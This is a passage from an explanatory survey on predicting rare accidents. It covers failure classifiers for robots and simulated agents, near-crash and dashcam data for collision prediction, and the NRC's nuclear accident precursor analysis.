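The assumption held in both test worlds, and the check was demanding. The researchers ran the humanoid for 20 million episodes to learn its true failure rate. If the strong agent had some common way of falling that the weak agents' falls did not reveal, the quick estimates would often have missed the true rate. Nobody could run the same check on a real robot, because 20 million episodes are possible only in a simulator.

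There are also reasons to expect the assumption to fail elsewhere. A learner that drives slowly through a bend won't skid there, even if a faster and more skilful driver does. The weak and strong humanoids also came from the same training run. Earlier versions are not always weaker, either. When Uesato and colleagues measured 50 versions from one run, reliability went up and down during training, and the last version was not the safest. Random testing was little help in choosing between them, since 36 of the 50 never fell over during it.

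The researchers also tried restarting each trained agent from the exact conditions that had led to failures during training. This often found failures faster than random testing, but it does not replace a predictor. One humanoid survived all of those conditions and still fell from others, because it had learned to cope with particular poses without becoming safe in general.

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) also trained a classifier on failures from an agent's own training. Their program alters one situation step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure, rather than picking the worst of a random batch. In a parking task, an agent may fail early in training because there is a car beside its space, and later learn to park there. Turning the agent's car to face the wrong way might make it fail again. Across parking,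 humanoid walking and self-driving tasks, this search found 50% more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were more varied.

Biagiola and Tonella point out that failures during training can be misleading. The agent tries some actions at random, so it may crash because of an unlucky action in a situation that was not difficult. Uesato and colleagues partly address this by giving their predictor the amount of noise as an input.

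### A guarantee about simulated rooms

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) presents a crash predictor for a small drone that flies between obstacles. Unlike the predictors above, it comes with a limit on how often it is wrong. The drone receives 20 depth images a second, and the predictor uses the latest four to decide whether the drone is going to crash. If it predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands. Stopping takes half a second, so a useful warning has to come at least ten images before the crash.

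The training data are simulated rooms with obstacles in random places. The researchers run the drone's existing policy in each room and record whether it crashes. A whole flight counts as one example, and the predictor is wrong about it if it gives a warning on a safe flight or no warning before a crash. The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new cases than on its training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

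error in new rooms ≤ error in training rooms + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

N is the number of training rooms. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the predictor from its starting point, which the researchers fix beforehand using separate rooms. (Strictly, they train a probability distribution over networks and draw one network from it for each room.) The further training moves the predictor to fit the training rooms, the larger the KL and the weaker the guarantee. For the drone's predictor, the researchers used 10,000 rooms to set the starting point and another 10,000 for the bound.

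Farid and colleagues tested the drone with obstacles scattered at random and again with extra obstacles hidden behind others. They also trained predictors for three versions of a robot arm that lifts mugs, where failure meant not getting the mug off the table or hitting it too hard before grasping it.

| Task | How often the policy fails (simulation) | Guaranteed limit on prediction errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on the real machine |
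|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middling policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

In the drone's 30 real flights, the predictor gave a warning before each of the 11 crashes and raised 3 false alarms. To find out whether a warning was justified, the researchers flew the same course again with the predictor switched off. With so few crashes, the result is compatible with a long-run miss rate as high as 24%.

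The guarantee is that the predictor will be wrong about at most 12.8% of simulated flights on average when the same policy flies in new rooms generated by the same random procedure. This bound does not apply to any particular room. It would cover real flights only if real rooms, images and movements followed the same distribution as the simulated ones, and no amount of simulated data can establish that.

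Farid and colleagues made their simulation more like the real drone flights, and the real flights more like the simulation. Their simulator replayed movements that they had recorded from the real drone. On the real flights, a computer drew the depth images, rather than a depth camera recording them, using the positions of the drone and obstacles from a motion-capture system. The drone tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the predictor could cope with a real camera. The arm did use a depth camera, and its middling policy is the only case in the table where the real error rate, 13.3%, exceeds the limit. The excess is far too small to be meaningful over 30 trials, but the researchers name differences between simulated and real camera images as a possible cause.

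A limit on total errors also guarantees little when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues give an example in which one run in eight fails and the predictor can observe only one of the two quantities that decide the outcome. The predictor with the fewest total errors never gives a warning. They therefore derive separate limits for false negatives and false positives that depend on how many failures the training data contain.

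The method is impractical for very rare failures. With δ = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the square root adds 2.2 percentage points to the limit on the error rate, even if training has not changed the predictor and KL is therefore zero. If the policy crashes once in a thousand flights, a predictor that never gives a warning has an error rate of only 0.1%, so meeting a limit of 2.2% does not show that a predictor is useful. Reducing the square root to 0.1 percentage points would take more than six million rooms. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that policies that succeed 99.9% of the time may need a very large number of training samples.

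### The missing combinations

Many accidents need several things to go wrong at once. Li and colleagues argue that traffic simulators nearly always vary physical conditions independently, so they do not produce dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility, at realistic rates. They add that even randomly varied driver models do not capture the full range of human error. Developers usually report how many kilometres they have simulated, but this figure does not show whether the simulations included deadly combinations.

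Suppose each of the three conditions is present on 1% of drives. A simulator that draws them independently will produce all three together once in a million drives. In reality, heavy rain makes the road slippery and also hides the car ahead, and a driver who cannot see it brakes late. If visibility is poor on half of the slippery drives, and the driver brakes late on a fifth of the drives with both, the combination occurs once in a thousand. The simulator produces it a thousand times too seldom. (These numbers are invented too.)

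This is a serious error when estimating the accident rate. It matters less when training a classifier, since the bandit result in *Online Learning 2* allows for badly wrong frequencies as long as the simulator leaves no danger out. Independent sampling can still produce the combination, and an engineer who suspects that it is dangerous can simulate it more often. If nobody suspects it, a search like Biagiola and Tonella's may still find it, since their program can change one condition after another wherever the predicted risk rises. Neither remedy helps with something the simulator cannot represent, such as the reflection in the glass door.

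A more direct approach is to copy the combinations from reality. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a fall predictor for a full-sized humanoid robot, which a single bad fall can wreck. From experiments with the real robot, they identified six causes of falls: faulty sensor readings, a push, a slipping foot, a tripping foot, delays in the control system, and a body that behaves differently from the model used in training. They reproduced all six in simulation and applied one to three at a time, matching how often they had seen each combination occur. This produced 81,920 recordings of falls.

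Nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall, so Meng and colleagues labelled the first two-thirds of each recording as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and left the part in between out of training. When the predictor detects a fall on the real robot, another policy takes over and makes the robot land softly. The researchers report a false alarm rate below 0.1% and peak contact forces 68% lower than in unprotected falls.

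This answers the objection for combinations that someone has already seen. It also relies on some of the real experience that simulation was meant to replace, because the causes and their proportions came from experiments in which a real robot got into trouble. A combination that never occurred in those experiments would get no weight, nor would any combination of four causes. Accident reports could similarly supply combinations for road traffic. *AccidentSim* (2025) generates videos of vehicle collisions from real accident reports, because the usual driving datasets contain few collisions.

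Li and colleagues propose other remedies. One is to learn simulators from recorded driving. These could reproduce the way conditions occur together, since they would sample the road, the weather and the other drivers jointly. Another is to test a simulator by starting it from the conditions before real crashes and comparing the spread of outcomes with what happened. That would be a much better test than counting kilometres, but their paper sets out a research agenda and does not report trying it.

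### Failure detectors since 2025

Recent work on robots that handle objects generates failures automatically. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, generate varied failures in a simulator and pair each with actions that would recover from it, so the robot can learn both to recognize a failure and to recover. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, alter successful runs, both simulated and real, so that they fail. They used the resulting collection of about 36,000 examples to train a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, to detect failures. It achieved the best results to date on three sets of real robot recordings that it had not trained on. In *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026), simulators that were themselves learned from data predicted real failed attempts better after training on simulated failures.

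How a system uses crash data can matter more than whether it has any. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot that learned from successful runs and collisions separately had a 5.34% lower collision rate in the hardest simulated office than one that only imitated successes. A version that mixed the two kinds of data collided more often than any other method tested.

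Two recent tests show what can go wrong when a detector trained in simulation is used on a real machine. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, trained a robot to steer a wire through the veins of the head, and a separate network to predict when the robot was about to fail. They ran the trained controller in simulation and labelled the last 20 steps before each failure, a little under three seconds, as dangerous. In simulation the predictor caught between 99.3% and 100% of failures, with false alarms on 0.8% to 6.7% of successful runs. One of its inputs was how much of the episode had passed, which may have made the task easier, because a run still going near the time limit is likely to fail.

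The team then made 20 runs in plastic models of the veins, and 14 succeeded. The predicted risk rose before the failures, but it was also high during some of the successful runs, so a score of 0.8 no longer indicated the same risk as it had in simulation. This matters because the system could pull the wire back automatically when the score stayed above 0.8 for six steps. Robertshaw and colleagues present this only as a proof of concept.

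The detector in *I-FailSense* (2025) made the more dangerous kind of error, missing failures. After training entirely on simulated robot runs, it still detected failures well in a different simulator. On recordings of real robots, it missed many more failures, although it became better at recognising successful runs. It did best on real recordings when the layers that detect failures had trained only on real recordings. The researchers could use real failures because a robot that fumbles an object does little harm.

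## Near misses as stand-ins for accidents

Near misses are much more common than accidents, and because they happen to real cars on real roads, a classifier trained on them does not pick up a simulator's errors. However, something prevented an accident in every near miss. A classifier that is never trained on cases where nothing prevented one may misjudge the cases that matter most.

### Escapes by skill and by luck

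A near miss is a real event that almost became an accident. The 100-Car study, which recorded 100 cars in everyday use for a year, defined this precisely for driving. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) define a crash as any contact that measurably transfers kinetic energy. A near-crash is any situation in which a driver, cyclist, pedestrian or animal has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre, approaching the limits of what the vehicle can do, to avoid a crash.

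By this definition, a driver who looks up from a phone and brakes hard just in time has had a near-crash. A driver who drifts across the centre line while texting, and drifts back without noticing, has not had one, even though they avoided a head-on collision only because there happened to be no oncoming traffic.

When a driver avoids a crash by braking, the near miss gives two training examples for a classifier that takes a state and an action. The state just before braking is labelled unsafe when paired with "carry on" and safe when paired with "brake". Because the driver did brake, the unsafe label depends on a judgement, or a calculation from speeds and distances, that carrying on would have led to a crash. A classifier that takes only the state gets one example, which can be labelled by what happened (no crash) or by what would have happened if nobody had acted (a crash). A safety filter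 needs the second label, because it is meant to intervene in such states.

In a lucky escape, the driver does something dangerous and nothing happens, so labeling the recording by its outcome would mark it safe. If one drift in 50 ends in a collision with an oncoming car, the other 49 recordings show the drift ending well. A classifier could learn the true risk from thousands of drifts that include the collisions. Without the collisions, it can learn that drifting is dangerous only if someone labels the drifts as dangerous despite their outcomes.

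Lucky escapes are also hard to find, because a car that drifts without incident leaves no spike in its sensor readings. Most collections of near misses therefore consist of accidents that someone acted to prevent. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, used 4,818 near-crashes from a much larger American study of everyday driving. They point out that the larger study found near-crashes by looking for sudden braking or turning, so it probably missed events in which the driver did nothing.

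### Learning from dashcam video

*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes a public collection of 1,500 clips from the dashcam company Nexar. 400 clips show collisions and 350 show near-collisions, which are close calls between the filming car and another vehicle. Both kinds are labeled as positive examples, with no distinction between them. The other 750 clips show normal driving. The cameras save a recording when they sense hard braking or sudden acceleration. The normal clips were recorded this way too, which should make it harder for a network to succeed by treating braking as a sign of danger.

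Ten people marked when each event happened and the earliest moment a driver should step in to prevent it. These two moments are 1.6 seconds apart on average. The test set has 1,344 shorter clips. Half are positive, and these stop 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds before the event. Moura and colleagues score models by average precision. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are positive, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. A model that guesses would score about 0.5.

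*BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of collision predictors that a team at Nexar trained on these data and a larger private set. The team started with V-JEPA2, a video network that Meta had trained to predict hidden parts of videos. It turns 16 frames, covering two seconds, into 2,048 patches of information. An added layer learns which patches to attend to, and a small network converts the result into a collision probability. Training V-JEPA2 along with the added parts, instead of leaving it as Meta released it, raised average precision in validation from 0.77 to 0.94.

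BADAS-Open was trained on the 1,500 public clips and BADAS-1.0 on 40,000 private ones, half of which show collisions or near misses. Goldshmidt and colleagues compared both with two earlier neural networks, UString and DSTA, and with a rule-based system that gives a warning when a detected object is too close. Besides the Nexar test, they used older collections of accident videos, from which they removed accidents that did not involve the filming car (92% of the accidents in one collection). The scores below for the two larger collections are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random accident above a random safe clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

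| Model | Nexar test (average precision) | DADA-2000 accidents (AUC) | DoTA accidents (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UString | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| DSTA | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Rule-based warning | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| BADAS-Open | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| BADAS-1.0 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The strong results in the Nexar column come from a test that mixes collisions with near-collisions, as the training data do, so a model could score well by recognising situations in which drivers brake hard and escape. The other two columns are more informative because their positive clips all show accidents. On those tests, BADAS-Open only matched the rule-based system, while BADAS-1.0 was clearly ahead on DADA-2000 and slightly ahead on DoTA. These figures are rough because each test had at most 40 safe clips, which the researchers cut from the beginnings of accident videos.

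These scores cannot show how much the near misses contribute. Measuring that would require training one network on collisions alone and another on the same collisions plus near-collisions, then testing both on collisions. The scores do show that training on near misses with cars does little to help a network detect other kinds of events. The public clips include only cars and trucks, and BADAS-Open detected noticeably fewer events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and far fewer involving animals.

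The next version addressed this gap with more data. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) ran BADAS-1.0 over millions of unlabelled drives and passed the clips it scored as risky to human annotators. They also searched Nexar's records for rare conditions such as fog and animal crossings. This produced 178,500 labelled videos, 24,100 of them positive. Another 34,900 show hard braking, which the team counted separately, and that seems wise because drivers also brake hard for red lights.

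On the Nexar test, BADAS-2.0 raised average precision from 0.925 to 0.940 and cut the false positive rate from 10.9% to 4.6%. It also predicted 79% of events with animals, up from 66%. But searching with an existing classifier mostly finds the kinds of events it already recognises, so the separate searches for rare conditions matter more than one would expect from the number of clips they found.

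Even the lower false positive rate, 4.6%, would be far too high if it applied to ordinary driving. An hour contains 1,800 two-second windows, so that rate would produce about 83 false alarms an hour. The real number should be lower, because ordinary driving is easier to judge than clips triggered by a hard brake or sudden acceleration, but we can't tell how much lower from a test in which half the clips are positive.

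Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, trained a smaller network of a different design on the Nexar clips and reached an average precision of about 0.75. Simple tests on its middle layers could detect whether objects were approaching or retreating and how fast they were growing in the picture. These cues precede both crashes and near misses, which is encouraging, but their presence in the network does not prove that its predictions depend on them.

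The newest model also proposes what the car should do. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) reports an average precision of 0.949 on the Nexar test and adds a test of avoidance, built from 100 real collisions and near misses. Each clip stops at the last moment when the driver could still have prevented a collision, and the model must plan the next four seconds. Of these clips, 89 are paired with a harmless clip from earlier in the same drive, in which the model must not brake hard or swerve. Braking hard every time avoids the collision in 98 of the 100 incidents but fails on 93% of the harmless clips. BADAS-3.0 passed both clips in 39% of the pairs, compared with 18% for the best other planner and 45% for the original drivers.

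BADAS-3.0 passed only 20% of the pairs when it chose, from six candidate paths, the one it predicted a human driver would most likely take. A model trained to imitate drivers learns from those who crashed as readily as from those who braked. The researchers then took other recorded clips, worked out which candidate paths would have hit another road user, and trained the model to choose the path closest to the driver's that hit nobody. This nearly doubled the pass rate. The method is a practical way to label which paths would have led to a crash when the driver skilfully avoided one, but it assumes that other road users would have moved the same way whatever the car did.

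Goldshmidt and colleagues also report different scores for BADAS-1.0 on the older accident collections than the 2025 paper. They give its average precision on DoTA as 0.998, up from 0.95 in the 2025 paper, but give 0.885, down from 0.94, on a collection with only 13 accidents that involve the filming car. The model is the same, so the results evidently depend heavily on how clips are chosen and scored, and small differences between models on these collections mean little.

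### What the larger sample measures

The statistical case for near misses comes from Li and colleagues, whose limit on estimating a rare crash probability p from N cases was a relative error of about 1/√(Np). They propose also counting as positive any case without a crash in which the estimated probability of a crash exceeded some threshold. If such near misses make up a share α of all cases, the share of positives rises from p to p + α and

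relative error ≈ 1/√(N(p + α)).

Suppose accidents have a probability of one in a million, near misses have a probability of one in ten thousand, and we observe 100 million cases. The 100 expected accidents give a relative error of 10%. Adding the 10,000 expected near misses reduces it to 1/√10,100, or about 1%, without any more accidents.

But the 1% is the error in p + α, which is about a hundred times the accident rate. To get back to p, one has to multiply by r, the share of these events that are accidents, which is 1 in 101. The same data contain only 100 accidents from which to estimate r, so its relative error is √((1 − r)/(10,100r)), or 9.95%. Combining the two errors gives

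√(0.995² + 9.95²) = 10%,

which is the error from accidents alone. The near misses have added nothing to the estimate of the accident rate. They can help only if r comes from somewhere else, such as a different set of data or an extrapolation from how close the near misses came.

The proposal is also somewhat circular, because picking out near misses by their estimated crash probability requires a model that can already estimate that probability. Nexar's annotators avoid this problem by judging for themselves what counts as a close call.

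A classifier can still benefit, because it has to tell dangerous states from safe ones and may not need the exact accident rate. For any state x,

P(accident | x) = P(accident or near miss | x) × r(x),

where r(x) is the chance that such an event ends as an accident when it starts from x. A classifier trained on accidents and near misses together learns the first factor on the right. If r(x) is the same everywhere, the classifier ranks states correctly and only its threshold needs adjusting.

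If r(x) varies, the classifier can rank a safer situation as more dangerous. In an invented example, slow, dense traffic produces an accident or near miss 1% of the time, and 1 in 200 of these events is an accident. At a fast country junction, the figures are 0.2% and 1 in 10. The classifier will rate the dense traffic as five times as dangerous, but the junction causes four times as many accidents. The value of near misses therefore depends on how steady the proportion of accidents is.

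### How steady the proportion is

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Near-crashes and crashes must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together across different settings.

The researchers considered it nearly impossible to test directly whether crashes and near-crashes have the same causes, so they compared the circumstances that contributed to each event, such as drowsiness or an icy road. Every factor that contributed to crashes also appeared in near-crashes, and the average number of factors was about the same, at 2.04 for crashes and 2.14 for near-crashes. The gap was wider in conflicts with the car ahead, where crashes averaged 2.93 factors and near-crashes 2.27. Each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with 23% more crashes, but the ratio of crashes to near-crashes changed with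 traffic density, road surface and the shape of the road.

The clearest difference was that drivers reacted in 66% of crashes but 95% of near-crashes. When the conflict was with the car ahead, they reacted in only 5 of 14 crashes but in all 377 near-crashes. This is partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires somebody to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues argue that near-crashes can still be used to measure risk, because a driver's reaction is not itself a risk factor.

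That argument is harder to accept for a classifier, because anything that slows reactions turns near-crashes into crashes and so raises r. Suppose tired and alert drivers cover the same distance. The tired drivers have 40 crashes and 200 near-crashes, and the alert drivers have 10 crashes and 100 near-crashes. Tiredness looks four times as dangerous as alertness if we count only crashes, but only 2.2 times as dangerous if we count near-crashes too.

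Guo and colleagues found that, for every factor they examined, adding near-crashes made the risk estimate more precise but also lowered it, understating the risk. They suggest reading the result as a lower bound. This is sensible when the aim is to find out which habits are dangerous, but a safety filter that underestimates a danger lets it through.

Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, examined the same 100-Car data using extreme-value statistics, which deals with the most extreme observations in a sample. They found a severe discrepancy between crashes into the vehicle ahead and the corresponding near-crashes. They concluded that, for this type of event, the study's crashes, not its near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety. This may be partly because the definition of "crash" includes even the lightest measurable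 bump. Under that definition, many of the crashes in such studies are themselves only stand-ins for serious accidents.

The larger study that Seacrist and colleagues used shows how widely the proportion can vary. They counted events in which the driver was at fault.

| Age of driver | Near-crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 185.2 | 23.5 |
| 20–24 | 156.8 | 17.9 |
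| 35–54 | 103.2 | 3.9 |
| 70 and over | 73.0 | 23.1 |

Drivers over 70 had the fewest near-crashes but more crashes than any group except teenagers. They had about three near-crashes for every crash, while drivers aged 35 to 54 had about 25. Judged by near-crashes alone, the oldest drivers would seem the safest, although they crashed six times as often as the middle-aged. Adding crashes to near-crashes hardly helps, because near-crashes make up most of the total. Guo and colleagues had found no significant difference between age groups in the proportion of crashes, but their study had only 69 crashes and could easily have missed a difference.

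Drivers were distracted, for example by eating or using a phone, about equally often before crashes and near-crashes, so distraction does not explain which events ended in a crash. Among distracted drivers who took evasive action, those who crashed braked later. The oldest drivers also braked late, with an average of 3.0 seconds left before impact in their rear-end near-crashes, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 seconds in the other age groups.

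The proportion of accidents to near misses, r, depends on the driver as much as on the road. Near misses recorded from human drivers reflect human reactions. A self-driving car does not get drowsy, but it may fail to recognise an overturned lorry that a human driver would brake for. Its r could therefore be very different, and nobody can measure it without observing accidents.

*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It concludes that near-crashes are a useful guide to moderate and severe events, but it leaves to future work the extreme crashes that a catastrophe classifier most needs to prevent.

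### Measurements in place of judgements

Having people watch video is slow, so researchers often use a surrogate safety measure, which is a stand-in for accident risk that a computer can calculate. A common one is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Li and colleagues consider such measures reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. A time to collision near zero is clearly an emergency, but values between 1 and 2.5 seconds have no agreed meaning, and many events below 1.5 seconds end safely.

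Time to collision is an ambiguous measure of danger partly because the same time can require different amounts of braking. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second will hit it in two seconds if neither changes speed, as will a car 40 metres behind and closing at 20. To avoid hitting a vehicle that keeps a steady speed, a car must decelerate at a rate of at least v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. That is 2.5 metres per second squared for the first car and 5 for the second. On packed snow, the first car might be able to brake hard enough when the second could not.

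Hard braking is even easier to record. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard-braking events from Google's Android Auto with ten years of police crash records in California and Virginia. In both states, stretches of road with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, even after allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes. Hard braking also appeared on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did. At a busy merge of two California freeways with more than 80 recorded crashes, the hard-braking rate was over 70 times the state's freeway average.

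The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a road with ten times as much hard braking has about 70% more crashes in Virginia but only 5% more in California. Using one state's coefficient to estimate crashes in the other would therefore give badly wrong results.

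The braking data also came from a recent month and the crash data from earlier years, so the comparison can detect only lasting features of a road, such as an awkward junction. That is useful for deciding which junction to rebuild, but it gives much less support for labelling the two seconds before a particular car braked as a near miss, which a classifier would need.

### A cup above a stone floor

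Some accidents have no near misses at all. The method in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) depends partly on people recognising states that are nearly unsafe, but the paper gives the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe while the gripper is closed and lost almost as soon as it opens, without the second or two that a driver might have to see a collision coming and avoid it.

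The robot might manage by staying close to behaviour known to be safe, which here means carrying the cup with the gripper closed. This fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal and the robot has to detect it to steer around it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that what the robot learns about dropping them will carry over to porcelain ones.

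Unlike a near miss, dropping a plastic cup in place of a more expensive porcelain one is a complete accident, so the robot can observe everything from the loosened grip to the impact. Somebody still has to label the drop as a catastrophe, because the plastic cup survives it. The plastic cup must also slip for the same reasons a porcelain one would. Plastic is lighter, so a grip that holds the plastic cup may be too weak for porcelain. Adding weight to the plastic cup would correct for this, but somebody has to anticipate the difference, along with others such as slippery glaze and hot tea.

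## Estimating accident risk from precursor events

Near misses can improve an estimate of the accident rate only if the proportion that become accidents is estimated from something other than the few accidents on record. Nuclear engineers calculate this proportion from a model of the safeguards that remained and how each could have failed. Traffic researchers extrapolate it from how close vehicles came to colliding. Both methods give each near miss a probability that it would have become an accident, such as 1 in 1,000, and a classifier can train on that probability instead of a label of 0 or 1.

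### The failures that did not happen

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has searched the records of nuclear power plants for precursors of core damage (broadly, melted fuel), which are events in which some but not all of the failures needed for core damage occurred. This Accident Sequence Precursor programme, described in Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), began shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its first report identified 169 precursors among about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. The event reports are unusually complete because the law requires plants to submit them and NRC inspectors work at every plant.

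The analysis uses an *event tree*, which starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid, and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and it ends either with a safe reactor or with core damage. The probability at each branch comes from a *fault tree*, which sets out the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would defeat that safeguard. To analyse a real event, the engineers adjust the model to match it:

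1. Set the probability of the initiating event that occurred to 1, and the probabilities of all the others to 0.
2. Mark as failed whatever failed or was out of service during the event.
3. Leave everything else at its usual failure probability, even if it worked on the day.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in core damage.

The total is the *conditional core damage probability*. It corresponds to r for near misses, but the engineers calculate it separately for each event. Step 3 matters most because it treats each safeguard that worked as one that could have failed.

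The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) classes an event as a precursor if its probability of leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in a thousand. The one-in-a-million threshold rises at plants where a permanent loss of the normal cooling route would carry a higher risk than that. A 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant did not count as a precursor because its probability was six in a million and the threshold there is 18 in a million.

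The programme also covers faults that had no consequences. At the Catawba plant, a failed controller left the ventilation for one emergency generator faulty for 274 days. In such cases the agency calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, and applies the same thresholds to the increase. Traffic recordings tend to miss lucky escapes of this kind.

According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening eliminated 141. Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors, and a tenth precursor was found without an event report. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten years since the programme began, and none was significant. The most recent significant precursor was in 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had several faults at once, including damage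 to the lid of its reactor vessel, and the probability was 6 in 1,000.

### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm damaged all six power lines connecting the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa to the grid. The reactor shut down automatically, two diesel generators supplied emergency power, and a steam-driven pump kept the fuel covered with water. About ten hours later, debris from the storm clogged a strainer in the system that brings cooling water to one of the generators. Operators opened a bypass, and the generator kept running. Grid power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours.

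The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) sets the probability of losing grid power to 1 and treats the strainer and a fire pump that was under maintenance as failed. It assumes that grid power could not be restored within 12 hours, since no power line was working again for 23 hours. It leaves the generators and the steam-driven pumps at their usual failure probabilities, although all of them had worked.

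The resulting probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. In the most likely sequence, which accounts for about 35% of the total, both generators fail, then both steam-driven pumps fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour.

The analysts also recalculated the probability under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Core damage probability |
|---|---|
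| Main analysis | 8 in 10,000 |
| No portable backup equipment | 78 in 10,000 |
| People five times as likely to make mistakes with the backup equipment | 19 in 10,000 |
| Generator with the bypassed strainer twice as likely to stop running | 15 in 10,000 |
| Backup equipment fails ten times as often as permanent equipment | 12 in 10,000 |

The portable pumps and generators, which US plants keep under a 2012 order from the agency, lower the estimate by a factor of ten. Without them, the storm would have been a significant precursor. But the evidence about this equipment is limited. Early data suggested that portable generators fail to start three to ten times as often as permanent ones, and the main analysis used a factor of three. The model's values for the chance that people make mistakes in using the equipment were only placeholders that its developers judged reasonable.

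The analysts also had to add a way for operators to bypass a clogged strainer, which the model lacked, and they gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. They reconsidered how often both strainers would clog together, because one storm fills both with debris and the pressure across the other strainer did rise, though not to the limit. They assumed that about one clogging event in eight affects both. Treating the strainers as independent would have made a double failure look far less likely than it was.

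The NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) adds that the water system that cools the generators depends on them for power, so losing either can mean losing both. The agency analysed eight other plants for a similar combination of failures and found that the risk varied greatly with site and design.

A classifier that monitors such a plant could train on this event with a label of 0.0008 instead of the 0 that the outcome alone would give. It would then learn the engineers' risk model, including any errors in it. Its advantages over that model would be speed and perhaps the ability to work from raw sensor readings.

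### When two events carry most of the risk

Precursors can also replace accidents in estimating an overall rate. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, use the approximation

accidents per reactor-year ≈ (sum of the conditional probabilities of all observed precursors) / (reactor-years observed).

Counting actual accidents gives a very rough estimate of risk. Wheatley and colleagues count five cases of core damage in 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about 3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. That average also combines old reactors with much safer recent ones. Their precursor estimate for recent American plants is below 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, and it can show changes over time that five accidents are too few to reveal.

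But 74 precursors are worth much less than 74 accidents would be. Hunter finds that two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk. If precursors occur independently, the relative error of the sum is

√(sum of squared probabilities) / (sum of probabilities).

The estimate's relative standard error would be 12% if all 74 precursors counted equally, but two of them make up 65% of the sum of the probabilities, which raises the error to at least 46%, about the same as for an estimate based on five accidents. Even this assumes the probability for each event is exactly right.

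Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports, because the agency repeatedly changed both its models and its rules for selecting events. The first two reports put the rate of core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979 and 1.6 in 10,000 for 1980 and 1981. Safety did improve after Three Mile Island, but the difference between these rates may not accurately measure the improvement.

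### Sequences missing from the model

The calculation assumes that the model contains the right accident sequences and gives the right probabilities for the failures that did not happen. Nobody can prove that a list of sequences is complete. Wheatley and colleagues report that the model of Switzerland's Leibstadt plant has more than 200 initiating events, millions of sequences and over 10,000 pages of documentation. They also cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

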